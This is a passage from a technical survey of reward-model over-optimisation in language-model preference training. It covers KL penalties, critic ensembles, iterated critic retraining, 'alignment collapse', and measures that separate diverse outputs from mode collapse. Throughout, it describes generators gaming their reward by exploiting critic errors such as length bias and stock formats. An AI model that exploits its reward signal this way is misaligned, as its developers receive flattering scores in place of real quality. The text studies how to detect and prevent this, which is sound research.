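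A gold critic, however, is a model rather than a person. It comes from the same family as the small critics and may share some of their mistakes, which the experiment would count as true value.

### The same rise and fall under DPO

DPO's implied scores can be wrong in the same way as a separate critic's. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on a dataset of Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

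Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak penalty did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing, so even a single pass through the data can be too long. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy, and its win rate declined almost at once. IPO limited the divergence better, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

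The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the data don't favour that particular formula.

Length was one of the shortcuts. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length alone explained more of the variation in the generator's log-ratios in weaker models and under tighter KL limits. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest feature available. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so length cannot be the whole explanation. The loss also barely constrains the probability of unranked outputs, as described earlier.

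Researchers found hardly any relation between how accurately a DPO-trained model's implied scores ranked pairs and how good its summaries were, so DPO's usual training statistics don't show when to stop training.

### What later work has changed

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Newer experiments have added to the original findings by examining the amount of data used to train the critic and the kind of critic.

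Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The proof treats the true values of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the others, so log M limits how good a choice the data can support. A separate argument shows that the divergence K also sets a limit. Beyond K ≈ log M, more divergence brings no more true value and risks over-optimisation.

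Adding more data therefore helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The rule also needs a correction for how many of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, a number nobody knows in practice. It still fit the experiments well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. The experiments used a gold critic of 70 billion parameters, smaller critics of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

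Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied critics that write their verdict as text. A 32-billion-parameter gold critic labelled pairs of stories, and the researchers trained smaller critics on the labels. Some gave a verdict at once, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning critics were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of pairs.

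The trained reasoning critics were usually worse than the direct critics for training generators. The researchers ran DPO on fresh samples with a frozen reference policy and rated the generators by Elo, a scale built from wins and losses, with the gold critic as judge. Generators trained against the direct critics reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the generator and critics had 4 billion parameters, the generator trained against the direct critic peaked at 961. The one trained against the reasoning critic peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while a generator trained against a reasoning critic with no special training finished higher, at 542.

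These results don't establish that reasoning itself does the harm. The two kinds of critic also learned by different methods, and the gold critic, which gives its verdict immediately, may share errors with the critics that do the same. A smaller check with another judge was inconclusive. Whatever the cause, a more accurate critic can train a worse generator, as in the four-candidate example, where 92% accuracy accompanied a complete failure.

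### When the KL penalty protects

Whether the KL penalty keeps the generator away from the critic's worst errors depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error X heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0, e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows. The probability of an error larger than x then falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in x.

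Suppose the critic overrates a sample from the reference policy by more than x with probability 1/x³. A generator could copy the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise produce outputs overrated by more than 1,000, which the reference policy produces once in a billion samples. This would raise its average critic score by more than 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead produced outputs overrated by more than a million once in 100,000 outputs, it would gain at least as much at a divergence of 0.0003. If the probability were e^(−x) instead of 1/x³, the first generator would have a divergence of 9.9.

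When the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, a generator can have an enormous critic score and almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet no more true value than that model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. No choice of the KL penalty weight β prevents it, and the target distribution does not exist because its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

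Real critics seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama model with a 7-billion-parameter critic, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. If 1% of outputs had used the best sequence they found, the average score would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. A stronger search might find worse cases, but on this evidence catastrophic Goodhart does not occur in ordinary training.

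Over-optimisation happens anyway, so the assumption that fails must be independence. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which true values follow a standard normal distribution and the critic errs only on mediocre outputs, those with true values between −1 and 1. Its errors on those outputs are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Fewer than one output in 10²³ has a true value of 10 or more, but about four in ten million are mediocre outputs with errors large enough to raise their scores to at least 10. Nearly every output that scores 10 or more therefore has a true value of 1 or less. Strong optimisation against this critic fails even though the critic is right on average at every level of true value and its errors are light-tailed.

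The KL penalty limits how far the generator can follow the critic, which protects the generator while the critic is still mostly right. Choosing that limit well requires some knowledge of the true objective, because the critic's score does not show where that objective peaks.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A developer can also correct the scores themselves by training several critics and lowering the score of any output on which they disagree. Suppose five critics score D at 1.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Their average is 0.3, well below the 1 that B and C receive. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares this average with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, here −0.2. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which gives 0.18 if the multiple is 0.5.

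Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula,

r̃(y) = −β log E[exp(−r(y)/β)],

where E is the average over the critics. For large β it approaches the plain average, for small β it approaches the lowest score, and in between it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. D gets 0.20 at β = 1 and −0.05 at β = 0.1. Caution therefore increases as the penalty weakens, which is when errors do the most damage.

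Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five critics on labels from a gold critic, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the critics' scores still led to over-optimisation, but the cautious rules for combining them did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single critic needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

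Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They trained 25 critics for each task, starting from five pretrained models that differed only in random seed. The critics were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two critics from different pretrained models disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as the generator trained. For summaries, best-of-n sampling with a single critic beat the original model in 85.3% of comparisons. The rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of critics from one pretrained model and 90% with an ensemble from all five.

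None of this stopped the lists or the long summaries, because all five critics scored them highly. If all five critics in the example scored D at 1.2, each of the three rules would give 1.2 too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as critics are added, the result approaches that of training on their average score, with a remaining gap proportional to 1/√n for n critics. Averaging cancels the critics' independent errors but leaves the ones they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that different seeds or even different models do not guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimisation reaches.

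The two experiments probably gave different results because of the labels. Coste and colleagues used a gold critic both to label the pairs and to judge the result, so any bias it had toward length would have counted as quality.

A developer can also penalise unfamiliar outputs without using disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict features taken from the critic, and treats a large prediction error as a sign that an output is unfamiliar. In best-of-n sampling, giving this signal a weight of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 curbed exploitation and kept most of the benefit of extra samples. This penalty should help with extrapolation errors, but it is less likely to help with a shortcut that already works on familiar outputs, such as adding an apology.

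### Exploitation and collapse are separate failures

As in the sorting example, the generator can be equally concentrated on good outputs or bad ones. At β = 0.02, it almost always produces D. This is mode collapse whether D is good or worthless, and the critic's scores are the same in both cases.

The outputs that exploit the critic can also be extremely varied. Suppose D is a family of 1,000 equally likely outputs instead of a single one, all worthless and all scored at 1.2. The effective number of outputs is then about 4 under the reference policy. At β = 0.02, it rises to about 1,000, while the average true value falls from 0.35 to almost zero. A developer who watched only the entropy and the critic's score would see both improve. The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found are a milder real example, since thousands of answers can share a format and differ in everything else.

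The two failures are separate, so fixing one may not fix the other. An ensemble that scores D correctly ranks B and C highest, but if it scores B only 0.02 above C, the target at β = 0.001 still makes B about a billion times as likely as C.

Pessimism can even narrow the distribution. Suppose C is good but unusual, and the critics' scores for it have a variance of 0.4. Subtracting half the variance lowers its score by 0.2, which at β = 0.1 cuts its odds against B by a factor of 7.4. The correction therefore suppresses good novel outputs along with worthless ones, which is a problem when the generator is supposed to find new programs or molecules.

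## What happens when the critic is retrained or replaced

A fixed critic fails when training moves the generator towards outputs that the critic never learned to judge. Developers can respond by collecting true labels for the generator's current outputs and retraining the critic on them, or by dropping the critic and training the generator on true measurements.

### What fresh labels correct

In the four-candidate example, the critic scores D at 1.2 although D is worthless. Comparing D with B or C would expose the mistake. Such comparisons make up only 3.5% of the pairs labellers see if the pairs are drawn from the reference policy, but half if they are drawn from the generator trained at β = 0.1.

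Suppose the retrained critic correctly scores D at 0 and keeps its other scores. At β = 0.1, the new target assigns 71% probability to B and 29% to C. Correcting the critic raises the average true value from 0.49 to almost 1. It also broadens the generator's output, with four samples containing 1.73 distinct good candidates on average, up from 1.27.

The old labels are still necessary, because the trained generator has almost stopped producing A. A critic trained only on the new pairs could give A any score, and since A makes up 60% of the reference policy's outputs, the generator could easily start producing it again. Retraining can also come too late. At β = 0.02 the generator produces D 99.97% of the time, so a thousand pairs would contain, on average, less than one comparison of D with a good candidate.

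Some methods update the critic without new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reweight the old comparisons by how likely the current generator is to produce them. In the example at β = 0.1, a comparison of D with B would count about 14 times as much as before, and a comparison of A with B hardly at all. In the paper, reweighting improved the critic's accuracy on current outputs, and the generator reached a higher final reward than under standard training, which stagnated. Reweighting should help most when a critic cannot fit all its comparisons at once, but it cannot help with outputs missing from the old data.

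*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead feeds the generator's internal states into the critic, because those states change considerably during training even for the same response. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a broader shift towards training the generator and critic together. It updates the critic at every step on a group of the generator's current responses. These methods keep the critic adapted to the generator, but only new labels add information about the true objective.

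### Four rounds with a retrained critic

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining with a simulated labeller, a 7-billion-parameter critic that served as the true objective. In each of four rounds, the current generator, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large critic labelled the pairs. They trained a new 70-million-parameter critic on these labels, then optimised the generator against it by reinforcement learning. The penalty strength was only 0.0001, so the generator could change a great deal. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

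They varied what carried over from one round to the next.

| Choice between rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new critic | The latest 1,000, a mixed sample of the same size from all rounds, or all labels so far | All labels worked best, and the mixed sample was slightly better than the latest labels |
| Critic to optimise against | The latest, the average or minimum score of all critics so far, or one critic with averaged parameters | Averaging scores or parameters brought little over using the latest critic |
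| Generator's starting point | The original model, the latest generator, or a model part of the way towards it | The original model was the most reliable |

In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence under all three ways of choosing labels. One of these used only the latest 1,000 labels, as many as in the first round, so more data alone cannot explain the improvement. Keeping all labels gave the fourth critic four times as much data, which probably explains most of its further advantage, since a mixed sample of constant size gained little.

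The critic's size also affected the results. With critics of 160 million parameters, using the average or the minimum of all critics' scores worked almost as well as training one critic on all the labels.

Restarting from the original model discards the damage from over-optimisation along with the rest of the previous round's training. Generators that continued from the previous round often could not recover once they had over-optimised. Their entropy had fallen, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with newly trained critics. Starting between the original model and the latest generator gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

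Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Wolf and colleagues put the critic's scores and the true scores on the same scale and compared their distributions. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, which the average scores did not fully show.

Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. A critic is performatively stable if retraining it on the outputs of a generator optimised against it produces the same critic. Repeated retraining converges to such a critic under known conditions, one of which is that a small change in the critic causes only a small change in the generator's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. In the target formula with β = 0.02, for example, lowering D's score from 1.2 to 0.8 reduces D's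 probability from 99.97% to less than 0.001%.

Wolf and colleagues measured the quality of the generators' answers but not their diversity, so the experiment does not show whether the good answers became more varied. Even with such small models, four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 processor for each seed and configuration, plus about 18 hours of scoring by the large critic.

### How the generator shapes the next critic

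Labellers see only what the generator produces, so a change to the generator also changes the next critic. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a game in which the generator moves first and the critic responds. Let θ stand for the generator's parameters, φ*(θ) for the critic's parameters after retraining on that generator's outputs, and J for the usual objective of average score minus KL penalty. The full gradient of the objective is then

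∂J/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∂J/∂φ.

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the critic as fixed. The second term multiplies the generator's effect on the retrained critic's parameters by the effect of those parameters on the objective. Gauthier and colleagues call it the parameter-steering term. Standard training omits this term even when developers retrain the critic every round.

A one-dimensional version of a case in their paper shows the effect the omission can have. Suppose the generator controls only the length y of its answer, in hundreds of words. The answer's true value is 10 exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), so the best answer has 200 words. The critic can only learn a score proportional to length, w × y, and a penalty of 0.1y² replaces the KL penalty.

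Suppose the generator already writes 200 words and w is 0.4. The critic predicts a value of 0.8, but the true label is 10, so retraining raises w to 5. The critic now scores this answer correctly, but training on the accurate label has also made it reward length more than twelve times as strongly. The usual gradient is 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, which pushes the generator towards longer answers even though every longer answer is worse.

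If both models keep making small updates, they settle at about 396 words, where the true value is only 3.1 and the critic's score is also 3.1. A developer who checked the critic on the generator's current outputs would find no error, because the error is in the direction in which the critic predicts improvement.

The steering term corrects that direction. At 200 words, a slightly longer answer would have almost the same true value spread over more words, so the retrained critic would have a smaller w. This change in w contributes −5 to the gradient, bringing the total to −0.4. A generator that followed the full gradient would settle at about 194 words, with a true value of 9.99.

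Gauthier and colleagues call the failure that results from ignoring this term "alignment collapse", which is different from mode collapse. The mechanism is more complicated with a more flexible critic. Retraining may correct the scores of the outputs the generator is exploiting, but by then the generator may have moved to others that the critic has not yet learned to judge.

The full gradient is not always a safeguard either. It maximises the retrained critic's score, which in the length example equals the true value of the current answer. If the critic generalises badly in some other way, the same gradient could favour outputs whose labels, when used to retrain the critic, make it overrate all the generator's other outputs.

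### Controlled tests of a foresighted generator

Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds an estimate of the steering term to the generator's objective. Computing the term exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the critic, which is impractical for large models. Their simplified version lowers an output's score in proportion to how much the critic overrates it and how sensitive that score is to the critic's parameters. It raises the score of an underrated output in the same way.

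The first test of this version used a problem where each output was a point in ten dimensions and the true value was a single peak of height 10. The critic was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, it trained on the 50 most recent outputs, five of them new. With ordinary training, the generator first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it. With FPO, it settled close to the peak, and the result held on average over five random seeds.

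The researchers then varied the critic while keeping the ordinary training method. Widening its layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the failure. Keeping every past output in the training data did too, even with the small critic, but enlarging the store from 1 to 500 recent outputs did not reliably help. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit of foresight by using a larger critic and keeping all labels, which Wolf and colleagues also found helpful.

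### The Llama experiment

The larger test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the generator. The critic was a DeBERTa model, deliberately limited by allowing only its final layer to change. In each of 500 rounds, the generator wrote eight short responses to one prompt and was then trained to imitate the one the critic scored highest. A frozen copy of the Llama model supplied the preference labels for retraining the critic.

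Gauthier and colleagues compared ordinary training with two forms of FPO. One used the frozen model that also supplied the labels to calculate how much the critic overrated each response. The other, called lookahead, estimated the overrating from the last two versions of the critic, assuming that if retraining had just lowered a response's lead over its rival, the lead was probably too large. In the lookahead run, this estimate had the correct sign for about 93% of responses.

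After training, each model answered all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and Qwen3.5-9B judged the answers in pairs.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

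Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed near 49% for all three models, so the gains did not come at a visible cost elsewhere.

The strongest result, from FPO with true preferences, is hard to interpret because that method used the true objective to choose among the eight responses, while ordinary training used only the critic. Some or all of its advantage may come from that extra information rather than from foresight. It also requires a true judgement of every candidate, which removes the usual reason for having a critic. Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, but its advantage is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 from a single training run.

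The frozen model's labels also had little to do with truthfulness. They favoured the response to which that model assigned the higher probability per token. The researchers compared the three trained models only with one another, so the test does not show that ordinary retraining made the original Llama model worse. The evidence for alignment collapse therefore comes mainly from the small controlled problems.

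The derivation assumes that the critic's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has one lowest point. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature at 81 points during the ten-dimensional experiment, and at every point the loss curved downwards in at least one direction. Still, the simplified correction usually pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the inverted matrix (average cosine similarity 0.956). The simplified version needs only one extra gradient calculation per output. The whole Llama experiment, including the evaluation, took about ten hours on a laptop, with some remote computing for the judge.

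### Training on measurements without a critic

In generative Bayesian optimisation, Oliveira and colleagues remove the critic and train the generator on real evaluations. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best design with few expensive tests. It normally relies on a statistical model to predict which untested design is most worth trying, and here the generator's own probabilities take over that job. One round works as follows:

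1. Train the generator on all measurements collected so far.
2. Sample a batch of candidates from it.
3. Measure each candidate, with whatever noise the measurement has.
4. Add the results to the data.

Before training, the method converts each measurement into a utility u, a score for how useful the result is. This score can be 1 if the measurement reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, or it can be the amount by which the measurement exceeds the threshold. In most of the tests, the threshold rose from the median of the measurements to their 99th percentile.

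The preference version then pairs measured candidates and applies the DPO loss, −log σ(s m), to each pair. Here m is the DPO margin of candidate x₁ over candidate x₂, and s is +1 if x₁ has the higher utility and −1 if x₂ does. The reference policy may be a pretrained model or a uniform distribution. For noisy measurements, the researchers use the corrected loss described earlier.

The threshold affects how many pairs contribute to training. If two candidates have the same utility, s is zero and the pair has no effect. When utilities are 0 or 1, about half of randomly chosen pairs differ in utility if the threshold is the median, but only 2% do if it is the 99th percentile. Another family of losses raises each candidate's log-probability in proportion to its utility, without using pairs, which also preserves the size of the differences in utility.

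Oliveira and colleagues prove that the generator approaches its target distribution as measurements accumulate, under several conditions:

- The utility function stays fixed.
- The generator can approximate the target as closely as desired.
- Extreme errors in the loss's gradient are rare.
- The loss is strongly convex in the model's outputs.
- Every possible candidate keeps at least some fixed positive probability, so that the method never stops exploring any of them.

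The corrected preference loss and the ordinary DPO loss have the same second derivative, σ(m)σ(−m) for a margin m, which approaches zero as the margin grows. Both losses therefore satisfy the convexity condition only while the margins stay within fixed limits. This contradicts the paper's claim that the corrected loss can satisfy the condition while the ordinary DPO loss does not.

With n measurements and N possible candidates, the error in a candidate's log-probability shrinks in proportion to √(N log n / n). This rate is of little use for realistic searches, where N can far exceed n. Even five-letter strings give N = 11.9 million, and the researchers' test on them used 144 measurements. Reaching the target distribution does not guarantee finding the best design, because the target can spread probability over mediocre ones. Finding the best design requires utilities that increasingly favour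 the best candidates, and the paper leaves the speed of this process to later work.

The tests compared the method with three methods that use a learned critic. VSD and CbAS train a classifier to recognise promising candidates, and LaMBO-2 steers a diffusion model. The tasks were finding the word ALOHA by edit distance, optimising artificial functions that imitate protein design, and improving a red fluorescent protein. The table gives averages over five random seeds for the best variant of each method.

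| Task | Trained directly on measurements | VSD | CbAS | LaMBO-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA, edits remaining (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 | not tested |
| Artificial protein, length 15, distance from optimum (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Artificial protein, length 32 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Artificial protein, length 64 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Real protein, stability (higher is better) | 3.28 | 4.20 | 3.65 | 3.19 |
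| Real protein, surface area exposed to solvent (higher is better) | 13,285 | 12,538 | 12,377 | 12,456 |

Direct training was clearly better than the other methods on the shortest artificial protein and on surface area, but clearly worse on stability. At lengths 32 and 64, its lead over the next-best method was smaller than the variation between seeds. It also had many variants, so picking the best one afterwards favours it. The best results on the artificial proteins came from the utility-weighted losses, so those results are weak evidence for the preference loss. Direct training was faster, taking 15 seconds on the ALOHA task compared with 43 for VSD.

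In the stability task on the real protein, the methods with the least varied batches did best, apparently because good designs lay close to the starting ones. In the surface area task, more varied batches led to better results. The measurements for both tasks came from FoldX, a molecular simulation program, so the generator could exploit errors in the simulation even without a learned critic.

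## Measurements that separate broadening from collapse

After several rounds of training, a developer needs to know whether the generator produces more distinct good outputs than before or repeats a few of them. The developer can't tell from either the critic's average score or the generator's entropy, as an example with three models shows.

### One hundred samples per model

Suppose a developer draws 100 programs for one prompt from each of three models, the reference policy and two trained generators, and tests them all. The reference policy writes 20 good programs that use 12 different methods. One trained generator, the broad model, writes 90 good programs that use 15 methods. The other, the narrow model, also writes 90, but they use only 3 methods.

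| | Reference policy | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good programs | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Kinds among them | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Good programs that repeat a kind | 8 (40%) | 75 (83%) | 87 (97%) |
| Pairs of good programs that differ in kind | 96% | 94% | 67% |
| Effective number of kinds, bad programs included | 90 | 20 | 4.7 |

The last two rows assume that the good programs are divided as evenly as possible among their kinds, and the last row also counts each bad program as its own kind.

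If the critic gives good programs a 1 and bad ones a 0, both trained models average 0.9. The effective number of kinds falls in both, because training removed 70 bad programs that all differed from one another. Repetition among the good programs also rises in both. The broad model has 70 more good programs than the reference policy but only a limited number of methods, so many programs must repeat. It still produces three more kinds of good program than the reference policy. Only the narrow model has collapsed, because it has lost at least nine kinds that were just as good.

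Comparing pairs of programs avoids the problem with repetition rates, because the share of pairs that differ barely depends on the number of good programs. That share therefore stays almost constant for the broad model and drops sharply for the narrow one.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Token entropy is the generator's average uncertainty about the next token. It is easy to track during training because it requires no judge and no comparison between outputs. However, it treats uncertainty between two variable names the same as uncertainty between two algorithms.

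Suppose one model picks quicksort or merge sort with equal probability at the first token and has no further choices in a program of 200 tokens. Its total entropy is log 2, or about 0.0035 nats per token. A second model always writes quicksort, in a program of the same length, but picks between two variable names with equal probability at ten points. Its entropy per token is ten times as high, and it can write 1,024 different programs, but they all use the same algorithm.

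The entropy of whole outputs has the same weakness, because it is the sum of two parts:

H(text) = H(kind) + H(text | kind).

The first part measures variety of method, and the second measures variety of wording within a method. Training can reduce the first while increasing the second. Token-level and output-level diversity can also change differently. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured both at each step of a controlled training pipeline, and found that imitation training and reward-based training affected them differently.

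The KL divergence from the reference policy measures how far the generator has moved, but not what it gained or lost. Suppose the reference policy spreads its good programs evenly over 17 methods, about the number needed for 20 good programs to include 12 different methods. Suppose also that the broad model spreads its good programs evenly over 15 of those methods and the narrow model over 3, and that bad programs keep their relative proportions. The divergence is then about 1.3 for the broad model and 2.7 for the narrow one. But a generator could also reach 2.7 without losing any methods, if the reference policy were right only 3.5% of the time and training raised that to 90% while keeping every method in its original proportion.

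### Comparing outputs with one another

Distinct n-grams is the number of different sequences of n words in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of sequences. It detects stock phrases and copied passages. But it also counts a program with renamed variables as new, and it falls as outputs get longer, because long texts reuse common phrases. Since preference training often lengthens outputs, researchers prefer an expectation-adjusted version, which compares the count with the number expected in random text of the same length.

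Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. An encoder model turns each output into a vector, and the measure averages the distances between pairs of vectors. Paraphrases end up near each other, so rewording alone adds little to the average. But nonsensical outputs raise it, because they lie far from everything, including each other. When Shypula and colleagues compared programs using embeddings from a code model, the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model consistently scored as more diverse than the instruction-tuned versions, although it wrote far more broken programs.

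An average distance can also rank a narrow set above a broad one. Suppose a model splits its samples evenly between two solutions at the maximum distance of 1. Half of all pairs differ, so the average distance is 0.5. If another model spreads its samples evenly over ten solutions, each at a distance of 0.5 from the others, its average distance is only 0.45.

The Vendi score corrects this by estimating an effective number of different outputs. It starts from a table of similarities between the n outputs, in which each output has a similarity of 1 with itself. With λᵢ for the eigenvalues of this table divided by n, the score is

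exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If similarity is 1 minus distance, the model with two solutions has a Vendi score of 2.0 and the model with ten has a score of 5.3. If similarity is 1 within a kind and 0 otherwise, the Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy over kinds, as in the last row of the table above. The reference policy then ranks far ahead of the broad model, because the score includes bad programs. To measure useful variety, a developer must first remove the bad programs and choose a similarity that reflects the differences that matter for the task.

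### Counting good kinds as the number of samples grows

The most direct measure is the number of functionally distinct good outputs. For programs, the developer can run each one on the same inputs and count those with identical results as one kind. The count depends on the inputs, since two programs that differ only on a rare case may look identical. It also depends on how programs are grouped. Quicksort and merge sort count as one kind if programs are grouped by their results, but as two if they are grouped by algorithm.

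It also depends on the number of samples. The table shows the average number of good kinds each model produces, under the same even spreads as before.

| Samples | Reference policy | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 |

With ten samples, even the narrow model beats the reference policy, which writes a good program only 20% of the time. The reference policy overtakes the narrow model at about 17 samples and the broad model at about 180. Whether training has broadened the generator therefore depends on how many samples the user can draw. Measuring at only one sample count can miss either the gain at small counts or the loss at large ones.

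A related measure is the best true score among n samples. If all good programs are equally good, this measure cannot distinguish the two trained models, because both almost always produce at least one good program in ten samples. It can distinguish them when some methods are better than others. Suppose one of the 17 methods is outstanding, and each is equally likely to be that one. The chance of finding it is then the number of methods reached divided by 17. With 100 samples, this is 69% for the reference policy, 88% for the broad model and 18% for the narrow one. With 1,000 samples, it rises to nearly 100% for the reference policy but does not improve for the other two.

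If the best score stays flat as more samples are drawn, that is a sign of collapse, provided better outputs are known to exist. The scores must come from the true objective, because the output with the highest critic score among many samples is often one that exploits the critic. The best score also doesn't show how many good alternatives there are, so a chemist who needs ten different molecules should also count the distinct kinds of good output.

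### Two studies that seem to disagree

Studies appear to conflict over whether preference training reduces diversity, largely because they measure diversity differently. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, using two base models on summarisation and instruction following. Reinforcement learning helped models handle new kinds of input, especially inputs very different from the training data, but it substantially reduced the diversity of their outputs.

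They measured diversity in wording with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, in content with sentence embeddings, and in logic with a model that checks whether texts imply or contradict one another. They applied these measures both to several outputs for the same prompt and to outputs for different prompts. Slides by Kirk and Mediratta illustrate the loss of diversity with the openings of replies. The more diverse set includes "Could you help" and "I'm thinking", while the less diverse one consists of variations on "Please help me".

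Shypula and colleagues instead counted distinct valid programs. They used three prompt formats and compared models from the same family, so the models differed mainly in how they were trained. The table gives effect sizes, which are the differences between two groups of models in standard deviations. A positive number means preference-trained models scored higher than models trained only by imitation.

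| Measure on programming tasks | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +0.51 | +3.19 |
| Distinct valid programs | +0.39 | +2.49 |
| Variety of syntax | −0.90 | −2.43 |
| Variety of wording | −0.63 | −1.20 |
| Embedding distance | −1.52 | −2.29 |

The last three rows match the findings of Kirk and colleagues because these rows measure the variety of all outputs, valid or not. The second row shows the opposite because it counts only valid programs. Similarly, the broad model in the 100-sample example has a much lower effective number of kinds than the reference policy but more good kinds.

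The gain in distinct valid programs is clear only for reinforcement learning. For DPO, the gains in the first two rows were too small to rule out chance. This matters for developers who train on preference pairs, because the headline finding combines the two methods.

Shypula and colleagues measured repetition among the valid programs by comparing them in pairs, since pairwise diversity does not fall just because a model writes more valid programs. Preference-trained models scored 1.31 standard deviations lower on this measure than imitation-trained ones. At 32 samples per task, they made up for this by writing more valid programs, but the imitation-trained models might catch up at several thousand samples, just as the reference policy overtakes the broad model at about 180. Shypula and colleagues call for work on whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner.

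Their pairwise measure can overstate diversity outside that comparison because it gives a distance of 1 to any pair in which only one program is valid. A model that alternates between one valid program and broken ones would score about 0.5, while a model that always writes the valid program would score 0. Comparing only valid programs removes the problem.

For ordinary text, the conflict is less clearly resolved. Shypula and colleagues also sampled stories for 100 creative-writing prompts and had a language model rate their quality and similarity. In a statistical comparison, they found that DPO produced a large gain in quality-adjusted diversity, with an effect size of 0.96. But the raw scores average 16.9 for both the DPO models and the imitation-trained ones, across four model families and sizes and three prompt formats. With DPO, quality rose but the stories became more alike, and the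 two changes roughly cancelled out.

Shypula and colleagues also did not test whether outputs for different prompts became more alike. A generator could give 15 good answers to every prompt and write them all in the same tone. Kirk and colleagues' finding on variety across prompts is therefore compatible with the gain in distinct valid programs.

### Different edits, the same few methods

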